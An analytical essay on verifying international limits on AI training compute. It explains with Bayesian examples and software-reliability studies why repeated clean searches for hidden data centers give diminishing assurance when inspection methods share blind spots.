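# Why repeated clean inspections of AI compute give diminishing assurance

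## What a clean inspection shows, and how clean results would add up if they were independent

Arms control agreements usually include verification, the checks each state uses to satisfy itself that the others are complying. Over the past few years, researchers have begun to design such checks for artificial intelligence, particularly for a possible limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Much of that work concerns data centers that a state has declared and that inspectors can visit. A harder task is to search for undeclared data centers. A search that finds one settles whether any exist, but a search that finds nothing may mean either that there are none or that the inspectors missed one. The natural response is to search again. How much assurance repeated clean searches provide depends mostly on whether a search that misses a data center once is likely to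 miss it again for the same reason.

### Why states might limit training, and what cheating would look like

Training a large AI model occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The amount of computation is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10^25 FLOP. The paper also gives the usual argument for a limit, which is that companies and states racing towards very capable systems may not stop to develop safeguards to keep those systems under control, and an agreement could let them all slow down together. Some proposals would go further and halt the development of superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) starts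 from such a halt.

Training also depends on data and algorithms, but Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are the easiest input to control because they are physical objects. The amount of computation is only a rough proxy for danger, and proposals differ on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for agreements or verification schemes. Four of them set a ceiling for a single training run, ranging a thousandfold from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

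Any such limit gives each state a reason to cheat, since a state that trains in secret while its rivals hold back could gain a lead. States are therefore more likely to sign rules they can check. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the checking into three tasks: making sure monitored chips do nothing forbidden, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that have escaped it. Inspectors know where to look for monitored chips and chip factories, but they do not know whether any chips have escaped monitoring.

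Here, a hidden facility means an undeclared site, or a linked group of sites, with enough AI chips to break the agreed limit. Analysts usually measure its size in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The definition includes linked groups because developers can spread one training run over several sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s, split across 20 data centers with 5,000 each. They guess that a 30% increase in cost would not deter a state determined to cheat.

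### Ways to look for one

Satellite images are the obvious place to begin because they don't require the suspected state's permission. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so analysts look for cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building, and infrared images may show the heat itself. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already uses satellite images to check what states have told it and to plan its visits. Satellite images are much less useful for finding small clusters, which don't need cooling equipment that would stand out.

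Electricity records are a second source of evidence, because a data center tends to draw a heavy, flat load day and night, while an office building's demand rises in the morning and falls in the evening. Investigators can get these records from the utility if it cooperates, or by espionage if it does not. Wasil and colleagues mention a precedent from economics, in which researchers compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected that the growth figures were too high. A flat load does not by itself identify an AI facility, though. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines among the sites with similar demand.

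Chip accounts work more like an audit. Inspectors start from the number of AI chips that factories have produced, subtract those whose location they have confirmed, and try to trace the rest, partly through customs records and large financial transactions. Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach to searching for data centers because fewer than twenty fabrication plants make the relevant chips, while the world has hundreds or thousands of sizeable data centers, most of which do no AI work. Auditors who find a shortfall know that chips are missing, but not where they are or whether anyone has gathered them in one place.

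Inspectors can learn a lot from a site visit if they go to the right place. MIRI's *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plain-language account of Scher and Thiergart's work, describes inspectors who count chips, check them for tampering and install cameras. All of this is possible with present technology. But visits to declared data centers give only indirect evidence about a hidden facility, through the chip accounts. To search for one directly, inspectors need the right to enter places the host hasn't declared. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host may not refuse, but Scher notes that no state has ever used this right.

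*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, drafts a model treaty and also notes that a data center needs researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, any of whom might reveal it in an interview. Whistleblowers could come forward unprompted if the reward were good enough. The paper takes as its example the US securities regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Its suggestions for AI include asylum for the whistleblower's family.

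Wasil and colleagues concede that none of these methods is foolproof, but hope that the strengths of one will cover the weaknesses of another. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect a combination of independent methods to find more than any one alone, though they think a determined state could still hide a large facility. How much a combination helps depends on how the failures of the different methods are related, and the same is true of repeated uses of one method.

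### How far verification had got by late 2026

No international agreement in force in early December 2026 limits AI training, and no inspectorate searches for hidden AI facilities. The United States and China, the two states whose participation would matter most, have only held talks. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that they also agreed to a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a round due in November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders left the summit without a formal AI agreement.

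They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Trump spoke there against global rules for AI, while President Xi called for coordination on safety. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both presidents wanted a human involved in any military decision that uses AI. His account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions neither inspections nor a limit on computing power. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding also falls in the area that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify. They expect only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons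 even after five years of serious effort.

They are more hopeful about rules on data centers. In 2025, they judged that states could not yet verify such rules but could do so after the same five years of work. Scher and Thiergart had reached a similar position a year earlier, finding that most of the mechanisms they surveyed needed years of research, although inspectors with generous physical access could often do without them. Progress since then has been mostly theoretical. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Chinese and Western researchers, still describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need further research and testing. Finding undeclared sites has received less attention than monitoring declared ones, an imbalance Koopmanschap and Barten found across the proposals they compared. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to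 AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes detecting "dark compute", meaning undeclared facilities, as a critical challenge for any agreement.

There is therefore no record of real inspections from which to estimate how often they would succeed. The example below uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy to follow. They are not estimates about any country.

### What one clean result is worth

A clean inspection is a search or site visit that ends without evidence of a violation. Suppose that, before any inspection, a state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has a hidden facility (the prior). Suppose also that one inspection has a 50% chance of finding the facility if there is one (the detection probability, d).

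Imagine 1,000 countries that all look alike to inspectors, 100 of which have one hidden facility each. Inspectors search each country once and find 50 of the facilities. The other 950 searches come back clean, including 50 in countries that have a facility. A state that knows only that its rival's inspection came back clean should therefore lower its estimate of the probability of a hidden facility from 10% to about 5.3% (50 in 950).

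Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. It takes its simplest form in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it is so divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. In this form the rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result if a facility exists, divided by its probability if none exists. If a facility exists, the inspection misses it with probability 1 − d. If none exists, a clean result is certain, provided inspectors follow up and clear any false alarms. The likelihood ratio is then 1 − d, here one half. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 18, which is a probability of 1 in 19, or 5.3% again.

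A clean inspection lowers the odds of a hidden facility whenever d is above zero, because it multiplies them by 1 − d, which is then below 1. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong for these inspections. Averaging gives the same result. The 10% estimate before the inspection is an average of the estimates that would follow each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. There is a 5% chance that inspectors find a facility, which would raise the estimate to 100%, so that result contributes five of the ten percentage points. The clean result has a 95% chance and must contribute the other five, so the estimate after it must be 5.3%. If finding a facility would raise a state's estimate, a clean result has to lower it at least slightly.

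A clean result may provide very little reassurance. If an inspection has a 1% chance of detecting a facility, a clean result lowers the estimated probability that one exists from 10% to 9.9%. A likelihood ratio near 1 means that the result was almost as probable with a facility as without one, so it carries almost no information, however much the inspection cost.

False alarms change the formula slightly. If an inspection of an innocent country ends in an unresolved suspicion with probability f, the likelihood ratio becomes (1 − d)/(1 − f). With f at 5%, a clean result would lower the probability in the standing example to 5.5% instead of 5.3%. A clean result is still evidence of absence as long as d is larger than f. The correction is small for any competent inspectorate, so it seems reasonable to leave it out.

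A more serious simplification concerns d, which is the chance of finding a facility anywhere in the country, not just of recognizing one during a visit. Suppose that the facility is equally likely to be in any of 100 buildings, that a round of visits covers 60 of them, and that inspectors recognize a facility in five cases out of six. Then d is 0.6 × 5/6, or 50%. If the inspectors visit only one building, d is at most 1%, however careful they are. An "inspection" with a detection probability of one half is therefore a substantial search. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) reports that the IAEA's modelling standards set a higher target, a detection probability of about 90% for significant diversions of nuclear material. At that level, a single clean result would lower the 10% to 1.1%.

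### Adding clean results together

To combine several clean results, one needs the probability that all of them come back clean even though a facility exists. It is a product:

- the chance that the first inspection misses the facility,
- times the chance that the second misses it, given that the first did,
- and so on, up to the chance that inspection n misses it, given that all the earlier ones did.

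So far this involves no assumption. The benchmark comes from adding one, which statisticians call conditional independence: given that a facility exists, missing it once does not make missing it again more likely. Each term in the product is then 1 − d, whatever happened before, and the product is (1 − d)^n. If no facility exists, all n inspections come back clean with certainty. The likelihood ratio of the whole series is therefore (1 − d)^n as well, and

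posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − d)^n

The independence assumption is conditional. It covers only the cases in which a hidden facility exists, and requires that in those cases each new inspection has the same chance of finding it as the one before. Even when the assumption holds perfectly, clean results are not independent in the everyday sense. In the standing example, the first inspection has a 95.0% probability of being clean. If it is, the probability for the second rises to 97.4%, because a hidden facility has become less likely, not because the inspectors have become worse at finding one.

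With a prior of 10% and d at 50%, the benchmark runs as follows.

| Clean results | Odds of a hidden facility | Probability | Fall due to the latest result (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | – |
| 1 | 1 to 18 | 5.3% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 1 to 36 | 2.7% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1 to 72 | 1.4% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1 to 144 | 0.69% | 0.68 |
| 5 | 1 to 288 | 0.35% | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1 to 9,216 | 0.01% | 0.01 |

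These numbers are very encouraging. When d is 50%, ten clean inspections reduce a 10% suspicion to about one in nine thousand. Weaker inspections can provide the same assurance, but it takes more of them. Reducing the suspicion from 10% to below 1% takes four clean results when d is 50% and 23 when d is 10%.

States that disagree about a rival's intentions can in principle agree on how far a given set of inspections should move them, which is useful for a treaty body. A more suspicious state that begins at 50% would be at about 3% after five clean results. It would still have more doubt than the state that began at 10%, but both would have divided their odds by 32. To agree on the size of this change, the states have to agree on d and on whether it stays the same from one inspection to the next.

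### Two meanings of "diminishing"

The last column of the table shrinks quickly. The first clean result lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points, the fifth by a third of a point, and the tenth by about a hundredth of a point. In this sense clean inspections give diminishing assurance even under the benchmark, because each one has less probability left to remove (only 0.69% before the fifth). The inspections are still equally informative, since the tenth clean result halves the odds just as the first did.

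These mildly diminishing returns can still be a good reason to stop. If each round costs the same, a government may decide that going from 0.35% to 0.17% is not worth another round, or that it is, given the harm a secret training run might do. Either way, it can trust the arithmetic behind its decision.

The stronger claim is that the factor by which each clean result multiplies the odds moves towards 1. In the running example, the first clean result would still halve the odds, but the second might cut them by a fifth, the third by a twentieth, and later ones by almost nothing. Let d_n be the chance that inspection n finds a facility that all earlier inspections have missed. The likelihood ratio of the n-th clean result is then 1 − d_n. Under conditional independence, d_n stays at 50%. If it fell to 5% at the second inspection, the second clean result would lower the estimate from 5.3% to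 5.0%, compared with 2.7% under conditional independence.

We can expect d_n to fall somewhat because a facility that has gone undetected through several inspections is more likely than most to be somewhere the inspectors do not go, or to give off little that their instruments can pick up. Whatever hid it from the first search may well hide it from the next. How far d_n falls depends on why inspections miss facilities, which varies a great deal from one method to another.

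### A case where independence nearly holds, and one where it fails

Suppose that a state has declared 1,000 racks of AI chips, switched off and under seal, and that its rivals suspect it of having emptied 50 of them to equip a site elsewhere. On each visit, inspectors draw 14 racks at random from the full list, open them and count the chips. If 50 racks are empty, the chance that all 14 are intact is about 49%, so each visit has about a 51% chance of exposing the violation. The state cannot prepare for a random draw, and the seals prevent it from moving chips between visits. A miss on one visit is therefore due only to chance and does not make a miss on the next more likely. If d is the chance that a single visit exposes the violation, the chance that n visits all miss it is very nearly (1 − d)^n.

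If anything, assuming independence is a little pessimistic. Inspectors who keep a record and skip the racks they have already opened will do slightly better each time, because the same 50 empty racks sit among fewer unopened ones. So dependence between inspections can also help the inspectors. A systematic search eventually covers every rack on a fixed list and leaves no doubt about the list, provided that the inspectors recognize an empty rack when they open one. But the list contains only what the host has declared. Inspectors will never draw a building that is not on it, and if the chips in that building never passed through the declared racks either, the count will come out right every time.

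Suppose a camera points at the outer wall of a warehouse, and a hidden facility, if one exists, has a 50% chance of showing in this view, perhaps through a cooling unit or unusual deliveries. The first recording shows nothing, so the estimate should fall from 10% to 5.3%. A second recording of the same view under the same conditions has a likelihood ratio of 1, because whatever hid a facility in the first recording would also hide it in the second. After ten recordings the estimate is still 5.3%, nearly 500 times the 0.01% that an analyst would get from the benchmark by counting them as ten independent inspections.

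Most real methods fall somewhere between the racks and the wall, and a single method can resemble both. A satellite may miss a building on one pass because of cloud, but the weather will probably be different on the next. If it misses a hall because the hall is underground, it will miss it on every pass.

Clean results give almost no help in telling whether the inspections are independent. Ten clean results in a row have a probability of about 90% if the inspections are conditionally independent, and 95% if all ten are really the same inspection. Because these probabilities are so close, any judgement about independence has to come from knowing how the inspections work and what would make them fail.

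## Blind spots that all the inspections share

Chips in a hall with cooling towers beside it are easier to find than the same chips in a disused mine. The benchmark ignores such differences because it gives every hidden facility the same detection probability. When some facilities are harder to detect than others, a clean result also gives inspectors evidence about which kind may remain hidden. An inspectorate that has searched a country five times without success can be fairly confident that there is no hall with cooling towers, but it may know hardly more than when it started about whether there are chips in a mine.

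The argument assumes that some hidden facilities are harder to find than others, and that whatever makes a facility hard to find hinders every inspection. This is enough to make each inspection less likely to succeed than the one before, even if the inspectors are competent and the builders never learn how the searches work.

### The most that clean results can do

In the simplest version there are only two kinds of facility. Let b, the blind share, be the probability that a hidden facility, if one exists, is of a kind that none of the inspections can find. Any other facility is findable, and each inspection finds it with probability d, independently of the others. (With b at 10% and d at 50%, the first inspection has a 45% chance of success overall, slightly less than in the benchmark. Raising d to make up the difference would barely change what follows.)

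If the facility is of the blind kind, all n inspections miss it with certainty. If it is findable, they all miss it with probability (1 − d)^n. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

probability of n misses = b + (1 − b)(1 − d)^n

Of the 1,000 look-alike countries, 100 have a hidden facility, and ten of those facilities are now in a blind spot that all the inspections share. The first round of inspections finds about 45 of the other 90, and the second finds about half of the rest. After ten rounds, the inspectors have probably found all 90 but none of the ten in the blind spot. Of the 910 countries that still have a clean record, ten (1.1%) have a facility.

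| Clean results | Probability of a facility, benchmark | Probability of a facility, b = 10% | Chance that a remaining facility is of the blind kind | Likelihood ratio of the latest result, b = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | – |
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.8% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 3.5% | 31% | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 47% | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 1.4% | 78% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.11% | 99% | 0.991 |
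| 11 | 0.005% | 1.10% | 99.6% | 0.996 |

After the first two or three inspections, the estimated probability is close to the benchmark, so an inspectorate would have little reason to suspect a problem. After the tenth, the probability is about a hundred times the benchmark. The eleventh inspection has less than a 0.5% chance of finding a facility that the first ten missed, and a clean result lowers the probability by about 0.005 percentage points.

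More inspections can shrink the second term of the formula toward zero, but the first term stays at b, so clean results of this kind can never cut the odds by more than a factor of 1/b. The odds start at 1 to 9, so they can never fall below 1 to 90 if b is 10%, or below 1 to 900 (a probability of 0.11%) if b is 1%. If half of all possible facilities are of the blind kind, the limit is 1 to 18, which the benchmark reaches after one inspection.

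Better instruments raise this ceiling only if they can find some of the facilities that current inspections cannot detect. Three inspections with a 90% detection probability achieve as much as ten at 50%, but further inspections still cannot reduce the remaining risk below 1.1%.

"Cannot find" may be too strong, since almost any facility might come to light by luck. If each inspection has a 1% chance of finding the hard kind, the odds that a hidden facility exists no longer have a floor. But once the easy facilities have been ruled out, halving those odds takes another 69 clean inspections, a decline too slow for most governments to notice.

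The 10% is an assumption, and a smaller b would matter less, but b has to be very small to be safely ignored. After ten inspections that each have a 50% chance of detecting a facility, the benchmark puts the probability that all of them miss it at about one in a thousand. If even one in a thousand possible facilities were undetectable by every inspection, that probability would roughly double. Relying on the benchmark over ten inspections therefore means assuming that fewer than one in a thousand possible facilities are undetectable.

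### If nobody knows the detection probability

Two kinds of facility are a crude picture, and a smoother one gives a similar result. Suppose that d could be anything between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Its average is still 50%, as in the standing example. For any particular value x, the probability of n misses is (1 − x)^n. Averaging over all the values gives

∫₀¹ (1 − x)^n dx = 1/(n + 1)

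After n clean results, the likelihood ratio of the next one is the probability of n + 1 misses divided by the probability of n misses, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The first clean result halves the odds, the second multiplies them by two thirds, the third by three quarters, and the eleventh by eleven twelfths. In the running example, ten clean results lower the odds from 1:9 to 1:99, a probability of 1%.

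This version has no ceiling on assurance, since every clean result still lowers the odds. But the decline is very slow, because halving the odds requires roughly doubling the number of clean results. The benchmark reaches odds of 1 to 9,216 after ten clean results, while reaching the same odds with d unknown in this way takes 1,023.

The same formula applies whether facilities vary from obvious to almost invisible, or are all equally detectable but nobody knows how good the inspections are. This is because a clean result is evidence of poor inspections in the second case, just as it is evidence of a facility that is hard to find in the first. Showing that facilities are much alike is therefore not enough to defend the benchmark. That would also require a good estimate of d, which nobody has.

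A uniform spread is probably too pessimistic for some inspection regimes, since it puts a 10% chance on a detection probability below 10%. The long-run result depends almost entirely on these low detection probabilities. If d is equally likely to be anything between 20% and 80%, its average is still 50%, but ten clean results leave a 0.14% chance that a hidden facility exists. That is about 13 times the benchmark figure, but only a seventh of the 1% left under the uniform spread. An inspectorate that could show that every possible facility had at least a 20% chance of discovery would recover most of the lost assurance.

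### Programs that people wrote separately and that failed together

Software engineers have tested the independence assumption far more thoroughly than arms controllers have. In a method called N-version programming, several teams work separately to write a program from the same specification. A safety-critical system then runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong on the same input, so the system can be much more reliable than any single version.

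Knight and Leveson ran the classic test of this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each student's program first had to pass 200 random test cases, a different set for each student. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

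Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. Some pairs tended to fail on the same inputs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the million inputs. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323, although it failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall.

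The students had made the same mistakes without talking to each other. For instance, more than one of them checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero at one of the points, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved two or more versions. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing may catch the slips that only one programmer makes and miss the misconceptions that many share. If so, testing selects for common faults in the way that clean inspections select for hard facilities. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. An inspectorate that trains all its teams on the same known sites might face the same trade-off.

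Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programmers who work entirely separately can produce programs that fail together. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would get it wrong. Two programs picked at random then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

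If the programs failed independently, the chance of both failing would equal the first term alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so separately written programs fail independently only in that case. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each show tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If both coins are tossed under the same condition, and the two conditions are equally likely, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%.

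The same formula applies to inspections, with facilities in place of inputs and the chance of a miss in place of θ. When b is 10%, a tenth of the possible facilities have a miss probability of 1 and the rest have one of 0.5. The average is 0.55, its square is 0.3025 and the variance is 0.0225. The square and the variance add up to 0.325, which matches the blind-share formula for two misses. This result holds even if no inspection influences another.

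Dependence can do harm even when failures are rare. In one case that Eckhardt and Lee analyzed, nearly 99% of the inputs cause no failures in any programmer's version, and the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000. A majority vote would need 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, but a designer who assumed independence would stop at five. In another of their cases, a few inputs each cause at least half of the versions to fail. No number of versions can then bring the majority vote's failure rate below five in a million, a floor that is the counterpart of the ceiling at 1/b.

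Two recent studies have repeated the test with AI systems as the programmers. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reused Knight and Leveson's specification and obtained 48 working versions from five different agent systems. If the versions had failed independently, about 115 inputs would have made more than one version fail, but 429 did. Versions by different agents, in different programming languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs, mostly because they had computed the wrong circle around three points. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mainly by removing faults that few versions shared. It reduced the worst case from 10,469 failures to 419, but the 95th percentile only from 429 to 419.

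Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tried twelve language models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five versions of a program achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the versions had failed independently, and only 24% when one model wrote all five. Failures coincided most on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Mixing models helped somewhat, but rewording the instructions made almost no difference. By analogy, inspectors would gain more from a different kind of instrument than from a new procedure for the old one.

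Knight and Leveson's experiment is good evidence that separate checks tend to fail together, but it is not evidence that some cases defeat every check. They limited their conclusion to the one program they had used, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered supporters of N-version programming who had attacked the work. The 2026 results make the basic finding hard to dismiss. However, software systems take a vote, whereas a single successful inspection is enough to expose a facility. Knight and Leveson never saw more than eight of the 27 versions fail on one input, so anyone who needed just one correct version would always have had one.

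It could hardly have provided such evidence, because the reference program decided what counted as a failure. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that a fault common to all 27 versions and the reference would have gone unnoticed, though they thought this very unlikely. Similarly, a blind spot common to all of the inspectors' methods would not show up in their records. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence in systems that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom. Their conclusion seems right for inspections as well.

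### What an AI data center shows from outside

The simplest reason one AI data center is harder to find than another is that it is smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the outward signs fade as facilities get smaller.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Steady power draw | Cooling equipment visible from above | Where similar equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
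| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 | about 100 kW | A few ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have units of this type |

The largest of these stands out because its cooling is unusual for a building of its size. Its chips fit into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A facility a tenth of the size doesn't have this mismatch, and one a hundredth of the size fits into a 12-meter container.

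Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection threshold at about 10 MW, based on a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognize data centers in satellite images. It identified every sampled data center above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. That is a very small sample, and it includes no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real threshold could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that they rely on a single piece of open research and that intelligence agencies may do better. However, the test measures only whether a program recognizes a data center once it has the right image, and finding one also requires somebody to look in the right place.

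Electricity records become less useful in much the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide that draw more than 10 MW, few enough for investigators to check one by one. Above 100 kW, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and that counts only buildings already labeled as data centers. A steady load of 100 kW could equally belong to a cold store or a telephone exchange, and the United States alone has millions of commercial customers of about that size.

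How much of this falls into the blind share depends on the limit the inspectors enforce. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a typical training run, so a thousand of them would reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest of the proposed ceilings, in about a month. To reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest, a developer would need nearly 300,000 of them for a hundred days. Inspectors enforcing the highest ceiling would mostly be looking for facilities that are easy to see in satellite images, at least if the chips are all in one place, whereas a facility that breaks the lowest one could look like an ordinary commercial building, such as a supermarket.

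A large number of chips can also be spread across small sites. In Scher and Thiergart's example of 100,000 H100s split across 20 data centers, each site would draw about 5 MW, a range in which nobody has tested the classifier. If one builder gives all twenty sites the same size and cooling, an instrument that misses one will probably miss the others too, so inspectors would not have twenty independent chances of detection.

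All these figures describe facilities that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, with deliberate concealment, inspectors cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of this range would be difficult to conceal. They describe the range of possible concealment as very uncertain. A builder who generates electricity on site leaves no record at the utility, whatever the size of the facility. Disconnecting the training network from the internet removes the traffic that signals intelligence might pick up. Seismic sensors can reveal an underground hall, but only if someone has already placed them nearby, and damping the machinery could keep them from detecting it. A builder who knows what inspectors look for can avoid it, so b is partly the builder's choice.

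### Whether different methods have different blind spots

Inspectors who combine satellite images with power records can still miss small facilities, because both signals depend on how much electricity a facility uses. A small facility uses little electricity, so it has little heat to get rid of. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the two methods as independent channels, because a building that looks ordinary may still draw a suspicious amount of electricity, and the other way round. This is a fair point about two facilities of the same size, but across sizes both signals weaken together as facilities get smaller.

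Suppose that half of all possible hidden facilities are large and half are small, and that each channel finds a large one with probability 90% and a small one with probability 10%. Each channel then has the 50% detection probability of the standing example. If the channels are independent for a facility of a given size, both miss a large one 1% of the time and a small one 81% of the time. On average they both miss 41% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent overall. Two clean results therefore leave a 4.4% probability of a hidden facility instead of 2.7%, so the shared dependence on size removes much of the benefit of the second channel.

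When several safeguards fail together for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Counting how many separate checks an inspection regime really has therefore requires asking what would defeat each one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed claim of independence for AI verification. It describes six "largely independent" layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Much of the analysis concerns declared data centers, but detecting hidden ones is one of its four main subgoals. The paper points out that a regime is only about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a cheater would target that one. So each layer's value against a hidden facility depends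 only on how much it helps detect such facilities.

| Layer | What it would do about a hidden facility | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make chips refuse forbidden work | Chips without the feature |
| Network taps | Nothing directly; this layer relies on tracking chips from the factory or on locked servers | Chips outside the tracking system |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Nothing directly; this layer also relies on tracking or locked servers | Chips outside the tracking system |
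| Whistleblower programs | Encourage staff to report it | A small, loyal staff |
| Interviews | Catch staff in inconsistencies | A small staff who lie well |
| National intelligence | Recruit sources, intercept messages, break into networks | A small staff and good operational security |

The first three layers use very different technology, and in a declared data center they may well fail separately. But inspectors can't use a tap or power meter on known chips to find a building they have never heard of. Against hidden facilities, all three layers depend on bringing chips into the system before anyone can divert them. Baker and colleagues partly accept this. They write that locked chips offer assurance only after someone has tracked down the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters, probably with satellite images and non-technical methods, and they call this mechanism only partly redundant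 with the other layers. They also expect existing chips to be hard to track. An undeclared stockpile from before the agreement could defeat all three layers at once.

The last three layers all rely on secrets being hard to keep when many people know them. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and that Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. But they warn that a violator might use only a small group of carefully vetted people and keep them under surveillance, and that automation may reduce the number of staff a project needs. Either would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence together. The sixth layer is probably the most independent of the three because it includes cyber and signals intelligence, which are less exposed to this problem.

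Baker and colleagues treat on-site searches for undeclared clusters as a supplement to the six, because inspectors first need a list of suspect sites, which would come from satellite images and open sources. They expect well-hidden sites to be hard to find this way. Even lists of data centers that nobody is hiding have gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that catalogs large AI data centers, draws its candidates from public sources and earlier research, then checks them against permits, company documents and satellite images. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the group expects some sites to be so obscure that no news report, rumor or database mentions them, and it thinks the gap is larger for sites below 100 MW.

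Very different inspections will fail together if they all rely on the same incomplete list of sites. One team might bring thermal cameras, another might count chips and a third might interview the staff, but none will visit a site missing from the list. If there is a 10% chance that the list omits a hidden facility, b is at least 10% for the whole program of visits, however good the teams are.

If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden facility and they all failed independently, six clean results would lower the probability in the standing example from 10% to 0.17%. If the three chip-based layers always succeeded or failed together, and the three staff-based layers did too, the six layers would amount to two checks, and the remaining probability would be 2.7%. Counting national intelligence as a third check lowers it to 1.4%. Real layers would not be perfectly correlated,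 so the true probability is probably between 0.17% and these higher figures. Still, "largely independent" looks too generous a description of the layers when theAI compute is in hidden facilities.

However, Baker and colleagues make a good argument that avoiding one check can expose a cheater to another. A state could put a data center underwater to hide it from satellites, but it might then have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and someone there might talk. When hiding from one method makes a facility easier for another to find, the two together can miss fewer facilities than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee make the same point about software, where two particular versions of a program that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together. Varied methods can therefore be very valuable, provided that they fail on different facilities.

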